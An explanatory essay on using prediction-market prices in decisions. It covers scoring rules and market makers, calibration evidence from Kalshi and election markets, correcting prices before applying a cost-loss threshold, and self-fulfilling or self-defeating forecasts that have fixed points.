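# Acting on prediction-market probabilities, and how the action feeds back into the price

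## What a market probability is and how it enters a decision

In a prediction market, people bet on whether a stated event will happen, and others read the price of a bet as the event's probability. The University of Iowa has run small markets on American elections since 1988, and commercial exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now list contracts on elections, economic statistics and wars. Many people who never bet check these prices when they have something to decide, much as they would check a weather forecast.

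The comparison to a weather forecast holds only when readers can't influence the event. Unlike a forecast of rain, a published 70% chance that a candidate will lose may affect the outcome by changing what her donors do.

The proposal to build markets mainly to inform policy choices comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who described it in *Policy Markets*, a web page he posted in April 1996 as a graduate student. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he called it a simple combination of two older ideas: speculative markets are good at gathering scattered information, and information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific decision. He called the result "decision markets", or "futarchy" when a government or other organisation runs on them, with people voting on the goal and betting on which policy serves it. By his account, most people he pitched it to were more interested in betting on the news,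 and real trials began only in the last few years.

The broader case for prediction markets found prominent supporters sooner. Arrow, Sunder and colleagues (2007), in *Statement on Prediction Markets*, argued that such forecasts could substantially improve decisions in business and government, and asked American regulators for a legal safe harbour for small-stakes markets. Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues (2008) made the same case in *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, published in *Science*. Their examples included markets among employees on the extent of a flu outbreak and the timing of a product launch. The managers who read the price control the launch date, whereas a company can do little about a national flu outbreak.

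### The contract and its price

The basic contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders buy and sell it at a price between 0 and 100 cents, which *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes as a consensus estimate of the event's probability. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a market probability of 30%.

The reason for reading it this way lies in what a trader stands to gain. Suppose the contract costs 60 cents and a trader believes that the event has a 70% chance. If she buys, she gains 40 cents when the event happens and loses 60 cents when it does not, so she expects

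0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 28 − 18 = 10 cents.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader thinks the event has a 70% probability. Her expected gain from buying the contract is 70 cents minus the price. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about average winnings, she should therefore buy below 70 cents and sell above it. In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, Chen and Vaughan (2010) give this argument for treating the price as a collective estimate.

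Her buying also moves the price. On an exchange where traders deal with one another, she first uses up the offers to sell at 60 cents, then those at 61, and so on. She has a reason to continue until the price reaches 70 cents, she runs out of money, or she becomes unwilling to risk more. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has a reason to sell to her as the price rises. Hanson's *Issues In Information Market Design* interprets making or accepting an offer as in effect stating that the probability is at least the price, if buying, or at most the price, if selling. Everyone who stays out in effect does not disagree for now.

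No fixed formula links the resting price to the spread of opinions behind it. A rich or confident trader pushes it further than a poor or timid one. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that researchers have raised caveats about equating price with probability but do not regard them as critical in typical applications. (How accurate prices have been in practice is a matter for the next section.)

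### Market makers and scoring rules

This kind of trading needs someone to take the other side. Hanson's 2003 paper describes a case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they know nothing about it. Nobody will accept her offers, so the price never reflects her knowledge.

A sponsor who wants that knowledge can pay for it by running an automated market maker: a program that always quotes a price, trades with anyone at that price, and raises the quote as people buy. One widely studied design is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, the program quotes

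price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The sponsor chooses the constant b. The larger b is, the more money it takes to move the price. The two prices always add to $1.

With b set at $100, the trader from the example above can move the price from 60 to 70 cents by buying about 44 contracts for $28.77, or roughly 65 cents each. She gains $15.42 if the event happens and loses $28.77 if it does not. At her belief of 70%, her expected profit is $2.16. If she kept buying until the price reached 80 cents, the whole purchase would have an expected loss of 66 cents, so she does best to stop at the price that matches her belief. The sponsor can calculate its largest possible loss in advance. Chen and Vaughan give it as b log N for N possible outcomes with equal starting prices, which is about $69 here.

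Her stopping point follows from the mathematics of scoring rules, which are older than prediction markets. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast she reported and what then happened. The rule is *proper* if a risk-neutral forecaster who cannot affect the event can expect no more from any other report than from her true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns her less on average. Write rᵢ for the probability she reported for outcome i. Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in this literature, and they pay as follows if outcome i occurs:

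- Quadratic (Brier, 1950): sᵢ = aᵢ + b(2rᵢ − Σₖ rₖ²)
- Logarithmic (Good, 1952): sᵢ = aᵢ + b log rᵢ

The aᵢ are constants, b is a positive constant that sets the stakes, and the sum in the quadratic rule runs over all outcomes.

A rule that pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened would fail the test. If she believes 70%, she would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, so she would exaggerate. The quadratic rule (with b = 1 and the aᵢ at zero) removes the incentive to exaggerate by subtracting the sum of squares. An honest report of 70% still earns 0.58 on average, but a report of 90% earns 0.50 and a report of 100% earns 0.40.

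A market can work as a chain of such scored forecasts. Anyone may replace the current forecast, and a trader who does so receives the score of her new forecast and pays the score of the old one. She therefore makes money only if her forecast scores better than the one it replaced, and the sponsor pays only for the last forecast.

Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who raises the probability of the event from p to p′ gets b log(p′/p) if it happens. In the example, that is 100 × log(0.70/0.60), or $15.42, the same amount she made by buying contracts. Chen and Vaughan show that replacing a forecast under this rule is always equivalent to trading with the market maker.

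A trader has an incentive to be honest only if she is risk-neutral, treats each trade as if it were her last, with no plan to mislead others now and profit from them later, and cannot affect the event. The last assumption is the most likely to fail once people act on the price.

### Advice, triggers and comparisons

The most familiar way to use a price is as advice when making a decision. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared Kalshi's forecasts of economic data with surveys and with forecasts drawn from older financial markets, and concluded that Kalshi provides a valuable benchmark for policymakers. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) quoted them on the promise of such markets for "informing monetary policy decisions". Diercks works at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper's conclusions are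 not the Board's. An official who uses a price as advice can still weigh it against other evidence, or distrust it when trading is unusual.

An automatic trigger removes that discretion. A city might commit to opening its emergency shelters whenever a contract on heavy snow closes above 30 cents. MetaDAO, a crypto organisation that uses markets to decide on proposals, already works this way. For each proposal it opens two markets, PASS and FAIL. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, the proposal executes automatically if the PASS price, averaged over the trading period, is at least 3% above the FAIL price. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* illustrates the same rule with a proposal to cut an organisation's token rewards by 70%. Under such a rule, traders know beforehand which prices produce which action, and when the gap is close to 3%, a modest purchase could determine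 whether the proposal executes.

MetaDAO's rule also compares markets conditional on different actions, and such a comparison can equally well serve as advice. In Hanson's 1996 example, one market takes bets on whether the United States will go to war and cancels them all if Bill Clinton is not re-elected. A second market takes the same bets and cancels them if he is re-elected. The first price estimates the chance of war with Clinton as president and the second estimates the chance without him, so a voter who cares about war can compare the two. The Iowa markets did something similar that year. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes how traders there priced each party's share of the presidential vote conditional on who became the Republican nominee. Republicans could have used those prices when choosing their nominee.

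Wang and Pfeiffer define a decision market as a set of conditional markets and a decision rule, which turns the final prices into a choice. The most obvious rule picks the action with the highest predicted chance of the desired outcome.

A single price doesn't show what an action would achieve. A finance minister who sees a recession contract at 40 cents learns that traders put the chance of a recession at about 40%, but not whether a tax cut would help. The price also already includes traders' guess about whether she will cut taxes. Comparing the price conditional on a tax cut with the price conditional on no cut is meant to show whether the cut would help, but the gap between them can still mislead. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson warned that conditional prices may go wrong when traders expect the decision maker to know something they don't. He called this problem decision selection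 bias and thought it was uncommon.

### From price to outcome and back

In all of these uses, the price influences what somebody does. If that action affects the outcome of the event, it creates a feedback loop, because traders who anticipate the effect adjust the price.

Textbook treatments usually leave out feedback from the price to the outcome. A set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *prediction markets* (2010), states the standard assumption that the outcome is independent of agents' choices. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, represents the alternative by changing one equation. The outcome ordinarily depends on underlying conditions and chance, but here it also depends on the price, so a different price would have produced a different outcome with everything else the same. His preprint is more a conceptual framework than a measurement, but he is right that measuring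 this influence requires estimating how much the outcome would shift if the price shifted. Price swings before an election do not establish whether the price influences the outcome.

The response function r(p) gives what the event's actual probability would be if the market showed p and people reacted to it. Its shape depends on who is reading the price.

A farmer who sees a 70% chance of rain may cover his hay. The market price he relied on can be wrong, but covering the hay can't make it wrong because it doesn't affect the weather. If the true chance of rain is 70%, it is 70% whether the market price is 20 cents or 90 cents, so r(p), the true chance of rain when the price is p, is flat.

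A campaigner working for a bill is in a different position. Suppose the bill has a 35% chance of passing if her group does not lobby and 50% if it spends the month lobbying, and traders think there is a one in three chance that it will lobby. They should price the contract at 40 cents, since 0.35 + ⅓ × 0.15 = 0.40. That price is sensible, but it isn't the probability of passage under either of her options. If she decides 40% is hopeless and gives up, the chance is 35%. If she decides to lobby, it is 50%, and she knows this before the traders do, so she can buy at 40 cents with an expected gain of 10 cents a contract. Holding contracts also gives her a new motive to lobby, because if she has a thousand of them, the month's work raises her expected payout by $150.

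Voters and donors are a harder case because none of them individually has the campaigner's power. Suppose a candidate stands at 20 cents and several thousand people are deciding whether to send her $50. Each can reason correctly that $50 will not change the result, and so treats the 20% as the farmer treats the forecast of rain. But if they all keep their money, she cannot afford to advertise and her chance may drop to 10%. Then r(0.20) = 0.10, and the forecast of her defeat was self-fulfilling, because publishing it made defeat more likely. Her supporters might instead be alarmed by the same price and volunteer, raising her chance to 30%, which would make the forecast self-defeating. Only a price with r(p) = p, a fixed point, is still correct after everyone has reacted.

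Nechepurenko further separates the audiences by how they respond. Some voters may drift towards an apparent winner or lose interest in a race that looks settled, donors and party officials move money and staff to where they seem useful, and journalists turn the probability into a story about momentum. The total effect depends on how strongly each group reacts and how much it influences the result. Traders can also anticipate these reactions. If they expect donors to abandon a candidate trading at 20 cents, they have a reason to sell immediately, and the price will then fall before the loss of donors that justifies it.

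## Acting on a price when the action cannot change the outcome

Suppose the farmer's haystack is worth $100. He can protect it from rain by covering it for $8, and if it rains on the uncovered stack, he loses all of it. Since his choice can't change the chance of rain, p, he only has to compare average costs. Covering the stack costs $8 and leaving it open costs p × $100 on average, so covering is cheaper whenever the chance of rain is above 8%.

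In general, if protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays to protect when

p > C/L.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. It assumes that protection prevents the whole loss and that the decision maker cares only about average cost. If the cover saves only four-fifths of the hay, it prevents a loss of $80 and the threshold rises to 10%. If losing the hay would bankrupt the farmer, he should cover it even at some probabilities below 8%.

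Suppose a farmer can pay $8 to cover hay that would lose $100 of its value in the rain, and a contract on rain trades at 10 cents. If that price means a 10% chance of rain, he should cover the hay, since he pays $8 to avoid an average loss of $10. But if only 6% of past contracts that traded at 10 cents paid out, the average loss is $6, and covering the hay costs $2 more than it saves on average. A gap of four percentage points between price and probability reverses the decision, so he needs to know how large that gap usually is.

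### Does the price measure what traders believe?

The early academic dispute was about a slightly different gap, between the price and the traders' average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders are risk-neutral, have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs, and are each too small to move the price alone. Such a trader bets her whole budget on "yes" if she thinks the event is more likely than the price implies, and on "no" if she thinks it is less likely.

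Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract. When "yes" costs 60 cents and "no" costs 40, the two sides match only if 60% of the money is on "yes". So 60% of the traders must have beliefs above 60%, and the other 40% must have beliefs below it. For any price π, Manski's condition is

π = the share of traders whose belief is above π.

A price of 60 cents is consistent with a wide range of average beliefs. The average is lowest if 40% of traders believe the event is impossible and the other 60% put its probability barely above 60%, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. It is highest if 40% put the probability barely below 60% and the rest are certain the event will happen, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 84%. In general, at a price of π, the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π². For the farmer's 10-cent contract, that range is 1% to 19%, which includes his 8% threshold.

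The same condition can make unlikely events look too likely. If traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the average belief is 10%, but the price is 16.7 cents, where the share of traders with beliefs above the price equals the price. Manski notes that Ali derived this condition for horse races in 1977 and suggested it as a reason outsiders win less often than their odds imply.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people rarely bet everything they have. They started with traders who have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

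x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means that she sells. Her bet is proportional to the distance between her belief and the price. Purchases and sales cancel only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Two equally rich traders who believe 4% and 16% would settle on 10 cents.

If traders have other attitudes to risk, the price no longer exactly matches their average belief. In simulations with beliefs spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the two usually differed by less than one percentage point, except when traders were risk-neutral. They called Manski's assumptions a worst case.

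They also had some field evidence. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Together, these figures imply that people gave him an average chance of between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion. In a football contest where about 1,320 players per game stated probabilities, the average answer was close to the price on a separate real-money exchange. That comparison leaves out players who often answered 0% or 100%.

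None of this helps the farmer much. Wolfers and Zitzewitz say that prices become less reliable near $0 and $1, or when opinions are widely spread. An error of one point hardly matters at 60 cents, but at 10 cents one point is half the distance to his threshold. The direction of the error also depends on how cautious the traders are. Those less cautious than traders with logarithmic utility pull the price towards 50 cents, and more cautious ones push it away.

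Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) raised a simpler objection to the whole dispute by asking who had ever claimed that the price was the average belief. It argued that supporters of prediction markets claim that the price predicts events well, and that Manski had not offered a better way of combining what people know. The farmer can agree, because he would be content with a price that matched nobody's opinion if contracts at 10 cents paid out 10% of the time. Forecasters call this property calibration. Manski's result does show that theory alone can't guarantee it, so someone has to check how often contracts at each price pay out.

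### How often Kalshi contracts pay out

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) give the most detailed count so far in *Makers and Takers*. They collected 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events from Kalshi's start in 2021 to April 2025. They kept only contracts with at least $1,000 of trading, in markets that had been open for at least a day, and recorded prices at daily intervals up to ten days before closing.

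Contracts with higher prices paid out more often, and at most prices the payout rate was close to the rate the price implied. But cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often. This pattern is called the favourite-longshot bias, after the racetrack terms for likely and unlikely winners. On average, buyers lost more than 60% of their money on contracts under 10 cents and made a small profit on those above 50 cents.

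It would be a mistake to conclude from that 60% loss that a 10-cent contract has a 4% chance. The figure averages the percentage returns on contracts from the very cheapest up to 10 cents, and small errors are enormous in proportion to a price of 1 or 2 cents. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the gap between price and payout. For all "yes" contracts together, with the price π in cents, it is

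average profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034π.

At 10 cents the average profit is therefore −1.4 cents, and the implied probability is 8.6%, which is still slightly above the farmer's threshold. The same calculation with their separate lines for each subject gives the following probabilities.

| Subject | Contract at 10 cents | Contract at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 9.4% | 92.1% |
| Climate and weather | 9.3% | 91.8% |
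| Financials | 8.9% | 91.4% |
| Crypto | 8.6% | 93.3% |
| Politics | 8.3% | 90.1% |
| Other | 8.1% | 92.4% |
| Entertainment | 7.4% | 89.0% |

Only entertainment contracts fall below 8%. These figures are rough, and the one for economics is especially uncertain because the constant in its line has a standard error of almost one cent. A straight line also fails at the lowest prices, where it would give a 1-cent contract a negative probability.

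Prices became more accurate as closing approached, but the bias did not disappear. On the line fitted to final prices, a 10-cent contract still has only an 8.3% chance of paying out. Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is weakening, because the slope for 2025 is smaller than in most earlier years. This makes little difference for cheap contracts, since the 2025 line gives a 10-cent contract an 8.4% chance.

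To explain why people keep overpaying, Bürgi and colleagues distinguish "makers", who post offers and wait, from "takers", who accept existing offers. Takers lost 31% on their average contract and makers about 10%, and takers bought most of the contracts at 10 cents or less. In their model, takers have more extreme opinions and would rather pay a worse price than risk missing the trade. The model can reproduce the data with modest disagreement and a small tendency to overstate low probabilities. Other explanations may also fit. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) notes that earlier research has traced the same bias to attitudes to risk, unequal information and the way markets are organised, so attributing it to one cause requires evidence from the market in question.

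### Fees, interest and thin trading

An error in a price can persist if correcting it is unprofitable, and the simplest reason for that is fees. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged takers, who accept existing offers, $0.07 × P(1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. The fee was 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and 0.63 cents at a price of 10 cents. Someone who thought a 10-cent event had a 9.5% chance would expect to lose money by accepting an offer to bet against it, because the fee exceeded the expected gain of 0.5 cents. Makers, who post offers, paid no fee then and could correct such errors, but Kalshi began charging them too after April 2025.

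Interest matters more for contracts that take longer to settle. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within a year, the contract trades at 9 cents, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. Someone who bets against the event pays 91 cents and expects to get back 95, a return of 4.4%, which is less than she could earn elsewhere. The bet earns more than 5% only if the price is above about 9.5 cents, so a contract can stay at almost twice the true probability without giving anyone a reason to sell.

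If money earns 5%, a one-year contract priced at 10 cents is consistent with any probability from 5.5% to 10.5%. The range shrinks if the exchange pays interest on traders' tied-up money. Over ten days, the same interest rate allows an error of only about a seventh of a cent, so forgone interest can't explain the bias that Bürgi and colleagues measured on Kalshi. It may explain older findings from the exchange InTrade. Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen found overpriced longshots there among contracts with a long time left, but no significant error close to closing.

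Thin trading makes it unclear what the price is. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on whether consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. Buyers had to pay 32 cents, and $33.60 was enough to buy all the contracts offered at that price. Betting against the contract meant, in effect, selling at 28 cents. A decision maker with a threshold of 30% would find the probability below it using the displayed price and above it using the price buyers had to pay.

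The Kalshi data give only weak support to the idea that busier markets are better calibrated, though Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) treats it as established, in theory and in practice, that more bettors make markets more accurate. Using final prices, the line for the least-traded fifth of contracts converts a price of 10 cents to a probability of 8.0%, and the line for the busiest fifth converts it to 8.7%. Bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth, but beyond that Bürgi and colleagues found no sign that volume improved prices, and larger individual bets did not improve them either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* likewise found that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets went with prices that were more compressed, meaning too close to 50 cents.

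Kalshi's prices run from 1 to 99 cents, so an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 can't trade at its true probability. Diercks and colleagues also warn that contracts on extreme economic outcomes often trade so rarely that the last price is out of date. If protection costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000, the threshold for buying it is 0.1%, and a price of 1 cent on such a contract gives almost no guidance on whether to buy.

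Diercks and colleagues also point out that even with heavy trading and no fees, a price can differ from the probability because some people buy contracts as insurance. A borrower who fears a rise in interest rates might knowingly pay 12 cents for a contract with a 10% chance, because it pays out just when he needs the money. If enough traders are in his position, the price includes a risk premium on top of the probability.

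### Evidence from elections, interest rates and weather

Results from the 2024 American election were much less favorable to prediction markets than those of the Kalshi study. *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt (a smaller exchange) predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

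In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman objected that the right test was calibration, and that Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate" by that test. He has a point about the method. If contracts priced at 60 cents pay out 60% of the time, those prices are perfectly calibrated, yet the favored outcome fails to happen in 40% of those markets. An exchange that lists more close races will therefore score worse on the percentage of correct calls. But his claim about Kalshi is too generous, given what Bürgi and colleagues found about low-priced contracts.

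Clinton answered that accuracy wasn't the paper's main point. He and Huang had found that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. That finding is harder for the exchanges to dismiss, because two different prices for the same contract can't both be the right probability. According to DL News, prices in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets also tended to reverse the previous day's movement. One day's price on one exchange is therefore weak evidence for somebody close to a threshold.

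The Iowa markets have a better reputation, but much of it rests on predictions of vote shares. Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues reported that in the week before the presidential elections of 1988 to 2000, these markets missed the two-party vote by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. The markets' average error 150 days before the election was about 5 points. These results are useful to someone who needs to know the vote share, but they don't show how often a 10-cent contract pays out. However, Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Berg and Rietz that found no favourite-longshot bias in Iowa's prices.

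In Federal Reserve staff research, Diercks and colleagues found that the outcome Kalshi traders rated most likely on the day before each meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee since 2022 was the one that happened. This was a statistically significant improvement over forecasts from interest-rate futures. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's average error was similar to that of the New York Fed's survey of professionals. Kalshi's forecasts were more accurate than the Bloomberg consensus of economists on headline inflation and about as accurate on core inflation and unemployment.

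Diercks and colleagues also describe the full distributions as well calibrated, but the interest-rate record provides little evidence about rare outcomes. The committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the sample has only about thirty. An outcome with a 5% chance at each meeting would be expected once or twice in thirty meetings, and distinguishing 5% from 3% would take far more.

They also have to get many of their probabilities by subtraction. If a contract on rates above 4% trades at 40 cents and one on rates above 4.25% trades at 22 cents, the prices imply an 18% chance that rates land between the two. Errors in either price affect the result, so if each could be off by up to 2 cents, the chance could be anywhere from 14% to 22%.

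Kalshi has since published its own, much larger study, covering 2.3 million bets from 2021 to mid-2026. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reports high precision, particularly for economic and financial markets, as measured by the Brier score. The Brier score is another form of the quadratic rule. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so perfect forecasts score zero and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

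This is the company's own claim, and it is also the wrong measure for the farmer. For events that happen 6% of the time, a forecast of 6% gets an average score of 0.0564, and a forecast of 10% gets 0.0580. The error that makes him waste money covering his hay changes the score by 0.0016, which nobody would notice in an overall average.

Calibration also varies between exchanges, even on the same subject. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites work by Akey and colleagues that found especially large bias in Polymarket's weather markets, but Kalshi's weather contracts at 10 cents were among the better priced in the table above. The Polymarket paper studies contracts on daily maximum temperatures. It warns that averages over all contracts can hide opposite errors in cheap and expensive ones, and can mix forecasts made far in advance with forecasts made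 close to the event. A farmer who uses Polymarket shouldn't apply a correction estimated from Kalshi prices.

### Correcting the price before applying the threshold

If the last trade is recent and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell is small, the price to correct can be either the last price or the midpoint between those offers. If the gap is wide, the midpoint isn't necessarily better than the last price. Diercks and colleagues found that midpoints could introduce new problems for unlikely outcomes, where the gaps were sometimes very large. It is safer to do the calculation with both the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, and see whether they lead to different decisions.

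The next step is to find out how often similar contracts have paid out, where similar means the same exchange, the same kind of question and roughly the same time to closing. One convenient way to turn that record into a correction is to fit

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b log(π/(1 − π)),

where π is now the price in dollars. With a = 0 and b = 1 the price needs no correction. With a = 0 and b = 1.25, a price of 10 cents becomes a probability of 6%, 50 cents stays at 50%, and 70 cents becomes 74%. Unlike a straight line, this formula never gives a probability below zero or above one. If the past contracts had as long to run as the current one, the correction already includes the usual effect of forgone interest, and he shouldn't subtract it a second time.

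A small record of past payouts is weak evidence of whether prices are accurate. If 10-cent contracts pay out 10% of the time, the share that pays out in a sample of 100 will typically be off by about 3 percentage points by chance. With 900 contracts, the typical error falls to 1 point if they concern separate events. Twenty contracts on tomorrow's temperature in the same city provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones. A farmer who sees 6 payouts in 100 has some reason to suspect that the price is too high, but hardly enough to lower their estimate from 10% to 6%.

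Often he won't need to. If the contract trades at 40 cents, a correction of the size found on Kalshi still leaves the probability far above 8%, so he should cover the hay. The choice is clear when the whole range of plausible probabilities lies on one side of C/L. At 10 cents, the figures in the table run from 7.4% to 9.4%, on both sides of 8%, so the choice could go either way.

But when the true probability is near the threshold, a mistake costs little relative to the possible loss. The average cost of choosing wrongly is L × |p − C/L|, the loss multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If the true chance is 7.4% and he covers the hay anyway, he wastes about 60 cents on average, which doesn't justify spending an afternoon on calibration data. A city facing a loss of $100 million has the same threshold if protection costs $8 million, but the same error would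 cost it about $600,000 on average, enough to pay for a careful study.

The threshold can be just as uncertain as the price. If the hay might fetch anything from $80 to $130, C/L is between 6.2% and 10%, a wider range than all the Kalshi corrections in the table. The farmer would then do better to find out what his hay is worth than to correct the price.

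## When acting on the price changes the outcome

A charity campaigning for a bill can't take the market price on the bill passing as given, the way the farmer could with the chance of rain. The price already includes traders' guess about what the charity will do, as it did with the campaigner's lobbying.

Suppose a contract on the bill trades at 80 cents. Traders think there is a 90% chance that the charity will campaign, and they put the chance of passage at about 83% if it does and 50% if it doesn't:

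0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.50 ≈ 0.80.

The charity's director sees a market price of 80%, decides that the bill is safe, and spends her money elsewhere. The bill's chance of passing is now 50%. She thought the price meant that the bill had an 80% chance even if her charity did nothing, but no trader believed that.

She needs the difference between the two conditional probabilities, about 33 percentage points. Say passing the bill is worth $3 million to her cause and the campaign costs $700,000. Raising the chance of passage by 33 points is worth about $1 million, so she should campaign. If she reasons from the price of 80% instead, she will think the campaign can add at most 20 points, worth $600,000, and she will cancel it.

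Nobody can work out that difference from the price alone. 80 cents would also be the right price for a bill that has an 80% chance of passing whether or not the charity campaigns. With the same 90% chance of a campaign, it would also be right for a bill that has a 98% chance of passing without the campaign and a 78% chance with it, perhaps because legislators dislike the charity.

She can get a better estimate if she already knows one of the two figures. Suppose she is sure that the bill has a 50% chance without her campaign. If traders think she is 90% likely to campaign, the bill's chance with a campaign is (0.80 − 0.1 × 0.50) / 0.9, or 83%. But she can't observe what traders think, and if they put the likelihood at 70%, the same price implies 93%.

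Philosophers have argued about a close relative of her mistake. Some of them hold that a person who is still deciding can't assign probabilities to her own options, and one worry behind this view is that she might treat being likely to do something as a reason for doing it. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, quotes the reply of the philosopher James Joyce. He agrees that such reasoning is always fallacious, but says that standard decision theory never permits it. The expected value of an act A is

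Σ (probability of state S given A) × (value of doing A in state S),

summed over all the states the world might be in, and the probability of A itself appears nowhere in the formula. For the charity, the 83% and the 50% belong in the calculation and the 90% does not. Had traders thought a campaign only 10% likely, the bill would have traded at about 53 cents, and campaigning would still have added 33 points.

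Askell adds that someone who enjoys defying predictions does have a reason to care what others expect of him, because their prediction changes how much he enjoys each act. The charity would have a similar reason if a donor had promised it a bonus for winning on a bill that looked lost. Without such an arrangement, the director should ignore the traders' opinion of her plans.

### Prices that people react to

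The response function r(p) is the event's real probability once people have reacted to a price of p. It applies to a single decision maker, such as the charity, and also to crowds in which each person has very little effect on the outcome.

Take a town where residents want the council to reopen a swimming pool, and where people are more willing to help when success looks likely. Suppose that

r(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

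If the local paper publishes a forecast of 20%, the pool's chance becomes 30%. If the paper corrects its forecast to 30%, the chance rises to 35%, and a forecast of 35% raises it to 37.5%. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 40%, which is a fixed point because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

In a second town, supporters relax when the pool looks safe and rally when it looks doomed, so that

r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

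A forecast of 20% now produces a 50% chance. A forecast of 50% produces a 35% chance, and a forecast of 35% produces 42.5%. Each correction overshoots 40% but halves the distance to it, so the forecasts settle there.

As long as both prices stay at 40 cents, the two pools will reopen equally often, and nobody could tell from the results which town is which. But if traders set the price 10 cents too high, at 50 cents, the first pool has a 45% chance of reopening and the second has a 35% chance. The self-fulfilling reaction makes the traders' 10-point error look like 5 points, while the self-defeating one makes it look like 15. This makes the calibration records in the previous section harder to interpret. Contracts that trade at 50 cents and pay out 45% of the time look only slightly overpriced, but the correct price may have been 40 cents.

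People's reaction to the price also changes how much an action achieves. Suppose a donation would add 5 points to the first pool's chance at any given price, so that r(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. The fixed point moves from 40% to 50% because the higher price brings in more helpers, so the donation adds 10 points instead of 5. In the second town, the higher price makes some supporters relax, so the same donation moves the fixed point only to about 43%. When the charity's director compares the chance of passage with and without her campaign, she should therefore include how everyone else would react to the price in each case.

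### Why a correct price usually exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like these made economic forecasting impossible. Any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and he thought this would necessarily invalidate it.

Two papers from 1954 formally analysed when a public prediction can still come true after people hear it and react. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered a commodity market whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, where voters may move towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). The three men found that a correct public prediction is always possible in principle if people's response to it is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps.

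Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the case of a single forecast by drawing a curve in a square. The published probability runs along the bottom, the resulting probability r runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve of r starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, so at least one published probability equals the probability that results from publishing it.

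In symbols, the same argument uses the gap r(p) − p. Because r(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. If r is continuous, so is the gap, and by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for some p in [0, 1]. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends the result to several forecasts that influence one another.

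The proof doesn't require people to be rational, and it allows their response to rise and fall any number of times. It became influential in economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on it in his 1961 work on rational expectations (the hypothesis that people's forecasts agree with what the relevant economic theory predicts), although Modigliani and Simon were both critical of that theory.

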